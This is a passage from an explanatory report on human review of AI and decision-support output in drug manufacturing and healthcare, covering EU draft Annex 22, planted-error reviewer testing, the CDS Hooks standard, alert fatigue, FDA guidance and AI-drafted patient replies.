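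Section 3.3 applies when a person makes the decision with input from a model and the company has reduced its testing of the model for that reason. The company must include the operator's responsibility in its description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5 it should also keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how much the model was tested, staff may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

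Under the draft, a company should also divide the expected inputs into subgroups, for instance by site, and test the model on all of them. Such testing could have revealed that the deviation tool underrated events at a packaging site. Section 4.3 would also require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To meet this requirement, a company has to know how often its staff make mistakes today, but most organisations have never measured this, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026).

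### The objections and the unfinished text

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, recorded in the notes of a February meeting that trade associations wanted a more flexible approach, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). The regulators replied that they had no current position on these points. By April the EMA had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an industry conference that one of the main themes was opposition to banning a whole technology. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on what a company uses the AI for and how the company controls it.

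That objection has some force. A language model that finds old deviation reports for an investigator poses much less risk than one that decides what caused a deviation, but a ban on the technology would cover both. The draft distinguishes critical from non-critical uses, but many useful tasks fall close to the line between them.

Drapeau, a consultant who advises drug makers on AI and staff qualification, explains why the draft's other safeguards fit language models badly, which is the argument for the exclusion. A company is supposed to test a model on data that was not used to train it, but it cannot inspect the vast body of text on which a vendor trained a language model. It is supposed to record which features of the data led to a result, but a language model asked for its reasons generates more text, which may not describe what the model did. Low-confidence results are supposed to be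 flagged "undecided", but a language model can give a high probability to a false sentence. The vendor may also change the model without the company noticing. Drapeau concludes that more of the assurance must come from the human reviewer. A regulator could accept these points and conclude instead that the exclusion should stay.

The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear evidence on "guardrails", which are controls that prevent, detect or contain bad output. The agency published its questions for the experts on the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*. It asked what human oversight companies would still need once they had guardrails, and whether that oversight was enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. According to the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex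 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics on the open first day. The EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and reserved the second day for its own drafting group.

The workshop suggests that the EMA may soften the exclusion, but the agency has not committed to this. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Pharmaceutical Online examined it on 4 November 2026. In February the EMA expected publication by the end of the year. The target in the work plan that Drapeau cites is to give the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, so publication could slip into 2027. Until Annex 22 is published, the exclusion is a proposal, and drug makers selling in Europe work under the existing rules.

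### Testing the model less and the reviewer more

Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who described the deviation tool in Pharmaceutical Online, reads sections 3.3 and 10.5 as letting a company test its model less if it makes the reviewer a documented and monitored part of the process. He thinks the reviewer requirement is harder to meet, because companies are used to testing software but have seldom had to prove that someone's reviews are consistent. Drapeau similarly says that the less a company can establish about the model, the more it needs to establish about the people checking it.

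The principle is sensible. If a company can tolerate one wrong entry per 200 suggestions and the model is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers need to catch only half of the errors. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, they need to catch 95%. But the company has to test the model to learn its error rate. If it cuts the testing too far, it won't know what share of errors reviewers need to catch, and it can't rely on even a strong reviewer to make up for the model's mistakes.

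The trade also assumes that people can detect the software's errors. An operator in a sterile filling room can watch the process he is responsible for, but a reviewer of AI text, as Drapeau points out, sees only a finished product, written in the same confident style whether it is right or wrong. People often use clumsy writing as a warning sign, since a colleague who doesn't understand a procedure tends to describe it vaguely. Language models remove that clue, so the reviewer has to compare each claim with its source, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

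Monitoring for "consistent performance", taken literally, would not be enough either, because a reviewer who approves everything in four seconds is consistent. The company has to measure whether reviewers catch errors, and the draft contains no method for that.

### Qualifying a reviewer with planted errors

Drug makers already test people and processes together in aseptic process simulations, where operators carry out a complete sterile filling run using a nutrient liquid that microbes would grow in, instead of the medicine. The run fails whether the fault lies in the room or in an operator's technique. Drapeau proposes treating AI review the same way. A person would be qualified to use one version of one system for one task, against criteria the company set beforehand, rather than being "AI qualified" in general. A change to any of these would mean reassessing the qualification.

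Suppose Osei's company wants to qualify her to review the impact items that version 4.2 of its model proposes for filter changes. Experts first assemble a set of past proposals and independently establish which are correct, then plant errors among them. The first four rows below are the kinds of failure that Drapeau lists as testable, and the fifth covers omissions.

| Planted error | Invented example |
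|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The proposal cites page 8 of a report that has six pages |
| Altered fact | The filter's pore size appears as 0.45 micrometres instead of 0.2 |
| Unsupported causal claim | The text blames the old filter for a past contamination whose cause nobody found |
| Task outside the intended use | The software recommends releasing a batch |
| Missing item | The experts have deleted the proposal to check whether the new filter soaks up the active ingredient |

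Osei reviews the set with her usual screens and under her usual time pressure. Any missing item she adds counts towards her detection rate. The company must also count how many correct proposals she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every false statement.

The test needs to be fairly large. If she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, she scores 90%, but her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If she catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%. These rates apply only to errors like the planted ones, and the experts can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so her detection rate for real errors may well be lower.

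Once she passes, the company can set its change-control application to enable her accept button only for the task and model version she is qualified for. When the vendor releases version 4.3, the button would stay inactive until the company had assessed whether she needed a new test. This works only if the vendor announces its updates. If the vendor changes a hosted model silently, the company will keep relying on her qualification for the old version.

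A one-off test also reveals little about how people check suggestions during routine work, so a company might want to plant errors in live work. But a deliberately false statement could then enter a regulated record with one click. The application would have to identify every test proposal, block it from being written to the record and show Osei immediately whether she had caught it. For a change involving sterility, a training copy of the system is safer.

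### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has used planted errors in live work for years, but the idea is older than baggage screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who said in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to improve the work of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

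The modern version is threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records the answer and gives feedback. The hit rate is the share of planted threats that a screener detects, and it corresponds to the detection rate of an AI reviewer. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass an image-interpretation test before returning to work.

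Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at the European airport they studied, and cite earlier studies with figures of about 80% and 90%. The screeners at that airport were trained and certified, and knew that the system plants threats, yet they missed about one in eight. Spotting a knife in an X-ray is very different from spotting a false claim in a validation summary, so these figures do not predict how well drug-company reviewers would do. But they suggest that a company whose safety case depends on people catching 95% of errors should measure how many they actually catch before relying on that figure.

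Screeners are also worse at finding threats when threats are rare, because people who almost never see one become more likely to answer "no". The planted images are there partly to make threats more common. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, which will cancel some of the benefit of a better model. The effect of rarity also matters for how a company designs its test, because a reviewer who sees 30 errors in an hour will probably be more alert than one who sees the same 30 among 600 suggestions over a month.

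Tiredness can also make reviewers less accurate. A CASRA newsletter (2018) describes a study of planted-threat data in which screeners' performance began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The hit rate first dropped by 2%, then declined faster later in the shift. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods. Draft Annex 22 has no such time limit, even where it might require staff to review every output.

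The planted images have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside a bag. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons, and their hit rates would then overstate their ability to find real threats. A drug company could make the same mistake by planting crude errors that its software never produces, such as an impossible date. It would do better to start from real errors found in audits and investigations, preferably ones that an earlier reviewer had approved.

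The comparison with airports doesn't fully fit Purolea's case, because a screener sees an image of the whole bag, including any weapon, while a reviewer of AI output sees only what the software has produced. To test for Purolea's omission error, an examiner would have to give the reviewer a set of manufacturing procedures that looked complete but lacked process validation, and see whether the reviewer asked for it.

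## Suggestion cards in electronic health records: the CDS Hooks standard

Hospitals often buy their electronic health record system from one company and some of their clinical decision support (CDS) software, which advises clinicians on diagnosis and treatment, from another. *CDS Hooks*, a standard published by the health-data standards organisation HL7 and now at version 2.0.1, gives the two products an agreed way to exchange data and advice. A hook is a set moment in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart or signing an order, when the health record system requests advice from an outside service. The service returns a "card", which the clinician can act on or ignore.

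The service may apply a simple rule about two drugs or run a large AI model. Its card has the same format either way, and none of the standard fields shows which kind of software produced the advice.

### One call, from signature to feedback

In an invented example, Dr Mensah prescribes naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a patient with a sore knee. The patient already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and naproxen adds to the risk of bleeding. When Dr Mensah clicks "Sign", the health record triggers the order-sign hook. According to HL7's *Order Sign*, this is one of the last events before an order stops being a draft. The naproxen order already has a dose and a quantity, but it is not yet in force.

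The record sends the service the hook's name, a unique identifier for the call, the doctor's and patient's identifiers, and the draft order. These data are in FHIR, HL7's format for health information, in which each prescription or test result is a separate "resource". The service also needs the patient's medication list, which the hospital can arrange to send with every call. HL7 calls this prefetching. It saves time, which matters because HL7 wants services to answer in about half a second.

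Alternatively, the record can send an access token, a temporary pass that the service uses to fetch data itself. The token in HL7's example expires after 300 seconds and lets the service read patient details and observations such as test results. Each token must be specific to one service and the current user, and HL7 recommends that the record revoke it as soon as the call ends.

The service finds warfarin on the list and returns a card. This version has shortened identifiers and leaves out the details of the new orders:

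```json
{
  "cards": [{
    "uuid": "card-71",
    "summary": "Naproxen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding",
    "indicator": "warning",
    "source": { "label": "Hospital drug-interaction guideline" },
    "selectionBehavior": "at-most-one",
    "suggestions": [{
      "uuid": "suggestion-1",
      "label": "Replace naproxen with acetaminophen",
      "actions": [
        { "type": "delete",
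          "description": "Remove the naproxen order",
          "resourceId": "MedicationRequest/naproxen-1" },
        { "type": "create",
          "description": "Order acetaminophen",
          "resource": { "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
                        "status": "draft", "intent": "order" } },
        { "type": "create",
          "description": "Order a clotting test in one week",
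          "resource": { "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
                        "status": "draft", "intent": "order" } }
      ]
    }],
    "overrideReasons": [{
      "code": "short-course",
      "system": "https://example.org/reasons",
      "display": "Short course with close monitoring"
    }]
  }]
}
```

| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| uuid | Identifies the card or suggestion in logs and feedback |
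| summary | Gives the advice in one sentence of under 140 characters |
| indicator | Sets the urgency: "info", "warning" or "critical" |
| source | Names the main source of the guidance |
| selectionBehavior | Sets whether the doctor may choose several suggestions or at most one |
| label | Supplies the text for the suggestion's button |
| actions | Lists what the record would create, update or delete |
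| overrideReasons | Offers reasons for the doctor to choose from if she dismisses the card |

Dr Mensah clicks the button to replace naproxen with acetaminophen (paracetamol). The health record, which has permission to change orders, then removes the naproxen and adds the two new drafts for her to sign, without involving the service.

The electronic health record can then send the service a feedback message with the card's identifier, the accepted suggestion, the outcome and the time. If the doctor had dismissed the card, the outcome would be "overridden", with her reason if she gave one. The message has no standard field for her name, so the hospital needs its own audit trail to show who accepted the advice.

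If a doctor ignores a card, the record sends no feedback, partly because she might still act on it later. This can inflate a vendor's acceptance rate. Suppose doctors accept 100 cards, dismiss 100 and ignore 800. The feedback messages alone would give an acceptance rate of 50%, although doctors accepted only 10% of the cards. The vendor could compare the messages with the number of cards it sent, but it still wouldn't know how many of the other 800 the record had displayed.

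### How suggestions can still reach the record

In the basic pattern, the service can only propose changes, and the health record system makes them after a clinician accepts them. This separation is sound, but several features of the standard can weaken it.

The example token is read-only because its scopes, the permissions attached to it, allow only reading. HL7 describes the token as a way to obtain data but does not limit it to reading. It does forbid the record system from giving a service any access that the current user lacks. Dr Mensah is allowed to write prescriptions, so a token that let the service write them too would not break that rule. HL7 also expects the hospital and the vendor to agree on the minimum access the service needs, which for a purely advisory service is read access.

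The actions in a suggestion must be accepted together. Dr Mensah can't order the new painkiller through the suggestion without also ordering the clotting test, even if the patient already has one booked for Thursday. The button mentions only the painkiller. Each action has a description, but HL7 lets the maker of the record system decide whether to display it. She may therefore find a test among her orders that she did not knowingly request, or sign the order without noticing it.

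Bundling is useful here because removing the naproxen without adding a replacement would leave the patient in pain. But the service could have offered the test as a separate suggestion and let her choose both. HL7 plans to loosen the rule. HL7's *CDSHooks Response*, part of the draft of version 3.0.0, adds a field that lets a service offer a choice among the actions, though "all" remains the default. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), a build report dated 24 November, includes a request to publish that version.

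Updates carry a different risk, because a service that suggests changing one detail of an order has to send back the entire order. Suppose another card offers to add a monitoring note to the patient's warfarin prescription. The service read the prescription when the daily dose was 5 mg, so its update includes that dose. While the card is on Dr Mensah's screen, a colleague lowers the dose to 4 mg on another computer. When Dr Mensah clicks "Add monitoring note", the update adds the note but also changes the dose back to 5 mg.

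HL7 lists advice based on outdated data among the standard's safety risks. It recommends that the record system remove a service's old cards when calling that service again, and has asked software makers how to balance speed against this risk. But the colleague's change might not trigger a new call from Dr Mensah's screen. A version check like the one in Osei's change-control system would prevent the error, and FHIR servers can support such a check by refusing updates based on an outdated version.

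A service can also mark one of several options as recommended, and HL7 allows the health record software to highlight or pre-select it. A dose that is already ticked could then enter Dr Mensah's order when she clicks "Sign", the same risk that pre-ticked boxes create in change-control forms. HL7 does not specify how the screen should behave, so each hospital has to test its own system.

The biggest exception is a field called systemActions, in which a service lists changes that the record system may apply without showing them to the user. These changes are not advisory suggestions, because nobody has to accept them. HL7's example response updates an order for an MRI scan and contains no cards. Such a change might only add an administrative code, but system actions use the same format as the actions on a card, so they can also create or delete a prescription.

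The health record system controls whether system actions are applied, so a hospital can refuse them all or allow only a few harmless kinds. System actions were added in version 2.0, according to HL7's *Change Log*, so a hospital that assessed its integration under version 1.0 should check this setting before upgrading.

HL7 intends the suggestions on a card for a user to act on, and the response has a separate place for automatic changes. Developers can confuse the two. One wrote in HL7's issue tracker that they had assumed health record software could read a card's suggestions and file them automatically. Software built on that assumption would file suggestions that nobody had accepted.

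Cards can also contain links to other apps, including links that the record may open automatically. HL7 warns that the user may then never see the card, and makes the service responsible for ensuring the app shows any advice the card contained. The app gets its own access to patient data, so the hospital has to check the app's permissions separately.

### "Draft" and "proposal" in FHIR

FHIR gives each request two labels that help other software determine whether to act on it. The "status" shows how far the request has progressed. A prescription with the status "draft" is unfinished or awaiting a signature, and it becomes "active" when it takes effect. The "intent" shows what kind of request it is. A "proposal" is a suggestion that authorises no action, whereas an "order" authorises others to act, for example a pharmacist to dispense a drug.

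In HL7's examples for the order-sign hook, the prescriptions have the status "draft" and the intent "order", because a doctor is writing an order but has not signed it. The acetaminophen prescription on Dr Mensah's card has the same labels, which also suit orders that software drafts from a recorded visit. A program that reviews charts overnight and leaves a suggestion for the morning should set the intent to "proposal" instead, since no doctor has started an order.

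That overnight proposal could have the status "active", meaning it is current and awaiting an answer. A pharmacy system that searched only for active prescriptions might mistake it for a real one, so the system also has to check whether the entry is labelled a proposal or an order. When a doctor agrees with the proposal, the record system can create a new order that refers back to it through FHIR's "based on" field. The hospital can then see both what the software proposed and what the doctor ordered.

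These labels work only if every program applies and follows them, and HL7's rules for card actions do not require a service to label a new order as a draft. A service could send a prescription already marked "active", and if the record system saved it unchanged, one click on a card would activate the prescription without the usual signature. The record system can prevent this by resetting the status to "draft" before adding the order to the doctor's list.

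### Alerts that doctors dismiss unread

Doctors can also reject advice too readily. Much of the evidence comes from medication alerts, which interrupt a prescriber with a warning about an allergy, a dose or a second drug. A prescriber who goes ahead anyway overrides the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from January 2026, cites override rates that can exceed 90%. It describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

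*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a 2025 study, found that 76% of the doctors surveyed considered alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. Dismissing alerts unread is the opposite of automation bias, since these doctors rely on the software too little. Haste may cause both, because a hurried doctor will tend to press whichever button clears the screen fastest.

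Override rates are as hard to interpret as the acceptance rates in Osei's company. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 alerts justify changing a prescription. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 950, or 95%. A doctor who picked 50 alerts at random to act on would also override 95%, but would on average act on only two or three of the 50 that justified a change. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, also warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care. The alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to proceed.

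*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes affect how quickly they break down common painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. A doctor who knows that a patient has already taken the drug without trouble has some reason to discount the warning, so many of these overrides may have been deliberate, though the figures don't show whether they were correct.

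### What makes prescribers respond

The effort needed to get past an alert seems to make a large difference. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Its rule-based software flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024. Doctors could continue past a "reminder". At a "warning", they had to revise the prescription or document a reason for keeping it. At the "mandatory" level, they had to revise the prescription before they could issue it.

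| Alert level | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued after review |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |

The mandatory figure follows almost directly from the rule, so it is weak evidence about the doctors' judgement. The difference between reminders and warnings is more informative, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. If it reserved warnings for clearer errors, doctors would have heeded them more often anyway. The study also used the software's rules to classify prescriptions as irrational, so it can't show how many of the stopped prescriptions were really wrong.

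How often doctors withdrew a flagged prescription also depended on the kind of problem. They withdrew 68% of those flagged for dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug did not seem to suit the diagnosis. A wrong dose is usually easy to recognise and correct, while whether a drug suits a patient depends more on judgement, and perhaps on facts the software did not have.

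In April, the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosing rule for mometasone, a nasal spray, in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason, so they can respond to a specific alert with an obvious correction even when it appears thousands of times. The share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors withdrew rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. By December it had fallen to 33%, about where the trend from January to March would have put it anyway, although three months is a short basis for a forecast.

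When a doctor documented a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist was online, the software sent the prescription to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the software issued it. Tang and colleagues count 1,384 prescriptions as reviewed by pharmacists, but in 295 of these, about one in five, the pharmacist did not respond in time. CMS does not let American hospitals treat silence as authentication of a chart entry. This case shows why such a rule is useful, because a log of "pharmacist-reviewed" prescriptions would include many that no pharmacist had decided on in time.

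Hospitals can also show fewer alerts. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes Valley Children's Healthcare, where staff had been closing pop-ups almost reflexively. Some alerts were redundant, and others reached the wrong person or came at the wrong moment. The hospital cut the total by 52% and nearly tripled the alerts' informational value. The researchers in the survey study also examined the effect of removing two types of non-critical alert, which together appeared about 13,000 times a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had been interrupting doctors without influencing them.

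These results are encouraging, but they come from individual organisations. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, discusses tiered alerts, required reasons for overriding serious alerts, and machine learning that suppresses alerts according to how each prescriber responds. Each has proved feasible at single sites. The machine-learning approach risks hiding warnings that a doctor has been wrong to dismiss, because it learns from that doctor's habits.

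### When the FDA treats decision support as a medical device

A company that sells decision support in the United States also has to establish whether its software is legally a medical device. If it is, the FDA's device requirements apply, which can include clearance or approval before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four criteria from the law, and software has to meet all of them:

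1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

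The fourth criterion comes closest to addressing whether the professional exercises judgement. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the method. It also recommends that the output for each patient include the relevant facts and note anything missing or unexpected. A note that the software could not read the kidney patient's scanned letter would have given the doctor a reason to open it.

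The FDA gives an example of software that fails this criterion even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but it does not adequately show which patient data it used or which factors most influenced the recommendation. It also doesn't give doctors enough information about the training and test data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

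By contrast, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass. It names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's conditions, and lists any expected information missing from the chart. A doctor with enough time and training can follow that reasoning and disagree with it.

A company can follow the CDS Hooks standard and still fail the FDA's fourth criterion, because a valid card does not have to contain this much information. HL7 requires a short summary, an urgency level and a source, but the longer explanation is optional. For non-urgent cards, the record software may hide the explanation until the doctor clicks for more. The company can describe its methods and testing in the product's labelling, but the output needs to include the facts about the particular patient.

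### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The main change concerns software that offers only one recommendation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to provide a list of treatments to stay outside device regulation. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

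The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions among its examples of software that can qualify for the exclusion. But Dr Mensah's card goes further, because it proposes a single replacement drug, acetaminophen. That is not the only appropriate option for a sore knee, since she might also consider physiotherapy or a different painkiller. The card would be more likely to qualify if it listed several choices.

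The FDA also moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The overall approach is the same, but the reason is now that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, therefore remains a device, as does software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a comparable tool that estimates longer-term risk.

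Covington points out that the FDA has not defined exactly when a decision becomes time-critical. Prescribing a routine painkiller for a sore knee would probably not qualify, even though the card appears just as Dr Mensah is trying to sign and move on to the next patient. Covington also notes that the revision does not address AI. The four criteria still apply to AI products, but makers have little specific guidance on how to explain a large language model's recommendation well enough for a doctor to check it.

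The agency also considers how automated the software is. A service that used system actions to change prescriptions would be hard to fit within the exclusion, because no professional could review the change before it was made.

For software that waits for a professional to act, the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion, but it does not ask for routine evidence that doctors read the explanation in practice. A maker could therefore follow all of the FDA's recommendations even if doctors dismiss its cards without reading them.

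## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

A drafted reply helps a doctor with work she already has to do, whereas a decision-support card interrupts her while she is busy with something else. Many patients can write to their clinic through an online portal. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians spent 50 minutes a day on their inbox, more than a third of it outside working hours. Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, has added a feature that drafts replies with a large language model.

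### From the patient's message to the sent reply

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied Epic's feature at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. When a message arrived, one model sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. The software combined the standing instructions for that category with the message and selected facts from the chart, such as the patient's age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, used these to write a draft. The clinician saw both the message and the draft, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply.

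One patient at the hospital had caught norovirus, a stomach infection, and was due to send in a stool sample. According to the AI draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks, so it would be best to wait that long. The doctor's reply was warmer and more specific. It advised waiting four weeks and explained what the hospital might do if the result was high.

For safety, clinicians at the hospital could not send a draft directly. They had to open it as a reply first, and the hospital required them to review the text before sending it. A patient can act on a wrong message within minutes, whereas staff may be able to correct a wrong line in a problem list before anyone relies on it.

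Clinician review also supports the feature's legal position. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues state that the feature falls outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation because it has no medical purpose and provides no decision support, and add that a clinician always reviews the output. Their position is debatable, since the norovirus draft gave advice on when to take a test. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, describe a similar case from a pilot in San Diego. A draft about elbow pain raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy, although clinical advice was outside the feature's scope. The physician replied that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

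### How many drafts clinicians use

The first American pilots ran in 2023 and their results were published in 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of the drafts available when they replied. They saved no time, but those who completed surveys before and after the pilot reported less mental workload and exhaustion. In San Diego, access to drafts was associated with 22% more time reading messages and 18% longer replies, but no significant change in the time physicians spent writing.

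Mandal and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate of use in a longer New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, which covered the logs of 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% refers only to messages that received a reply, clinicians used about 4% of all drafts.

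The median response took 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. In many cases, the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts offset this saving.

Use was much higher in the Dutch hospital, but most replies that began from a draft kept little of it. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and began 529 of them (58%) from the draft. In 302 of those 529, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft. Some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by mistake, and others presumably read it and started again. Only 227 replies, a quarter of all those sent, kept a tenth or more. Use also varied widely by specialty, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics.

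The Dutch clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page. They took longer to start, 53 seconds compared with 34, because they had to read the draft as well as the message. There was no meaningful difference in total time, which was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it.

Later evidence is broadly similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found that the drafts were little used in live pilots, almost always needed edits and did not consistently save time. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a study in which the drafts did not reduce after-hours work.

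### Why clinicians rewrite so much

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. They started with 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large health system, used 144,000 of them to train models, and measured editing on three test sets with 700 messages in total. The hospital was not yet using AI drafts for live messages, so nobody observed clinicians editing them. Instead, a specially trained model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete.

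Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models. Its drafts contained 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the draft text matched anything the clinicians had written. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score and concluded that the drafts would cut editing by about 26%. They tested the commercial models on only 100 partly synthetic messages, and newer models may do better.

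A draft can score low without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians differ so much in what they tell patients that even a competent colleague's reply would need heavy rewriting. A more capable model would not solve this unless it also learned the individual clinician's habits.

The models also tended to give answers where clinicians asked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies. Such questions appeared in only 2% of the drafts from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, when the models had no special training or guidance. Those drafts gave a medical assessment, such as an explanation of a symptom, 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes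 a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* also reports shortcomings in information gathering, in 37% of 139 drafts written in reply to general questions. The model had access to patients' medications but not their doctors' notes, which made it even more important for the drafts to ask patients for information.

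Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, thinks that editing 75% of a draft may take more effort than writing a reply from scratch. He guesses that the share would have to fall below 30% for drafts to help substantially. The best models in the study produced drafts that needed much more editing than that.

### What starting from a draft does to the reply

Clinicians often stop editing an AI draft before it matches what they would have written themselves, although the Dartmouth method assumes they continue until it does. For *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the AI what to change.

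Doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One left in advice to wait a week before hair washing, although he tells his own patients to wait two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Knowingly accepting the software's version in this way is a mild form of automation bias. Another doctor said that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". The advice may be safe, but the patient receives it under the name of a doctor who would have given different advice.

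The drafts improved the answers overall. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones. One of the harmful answers told a patient that they could resume daily activities after surgery, with no further detail. Doctors writing from scratch worried about forgetting something, and their answers averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited drafts.

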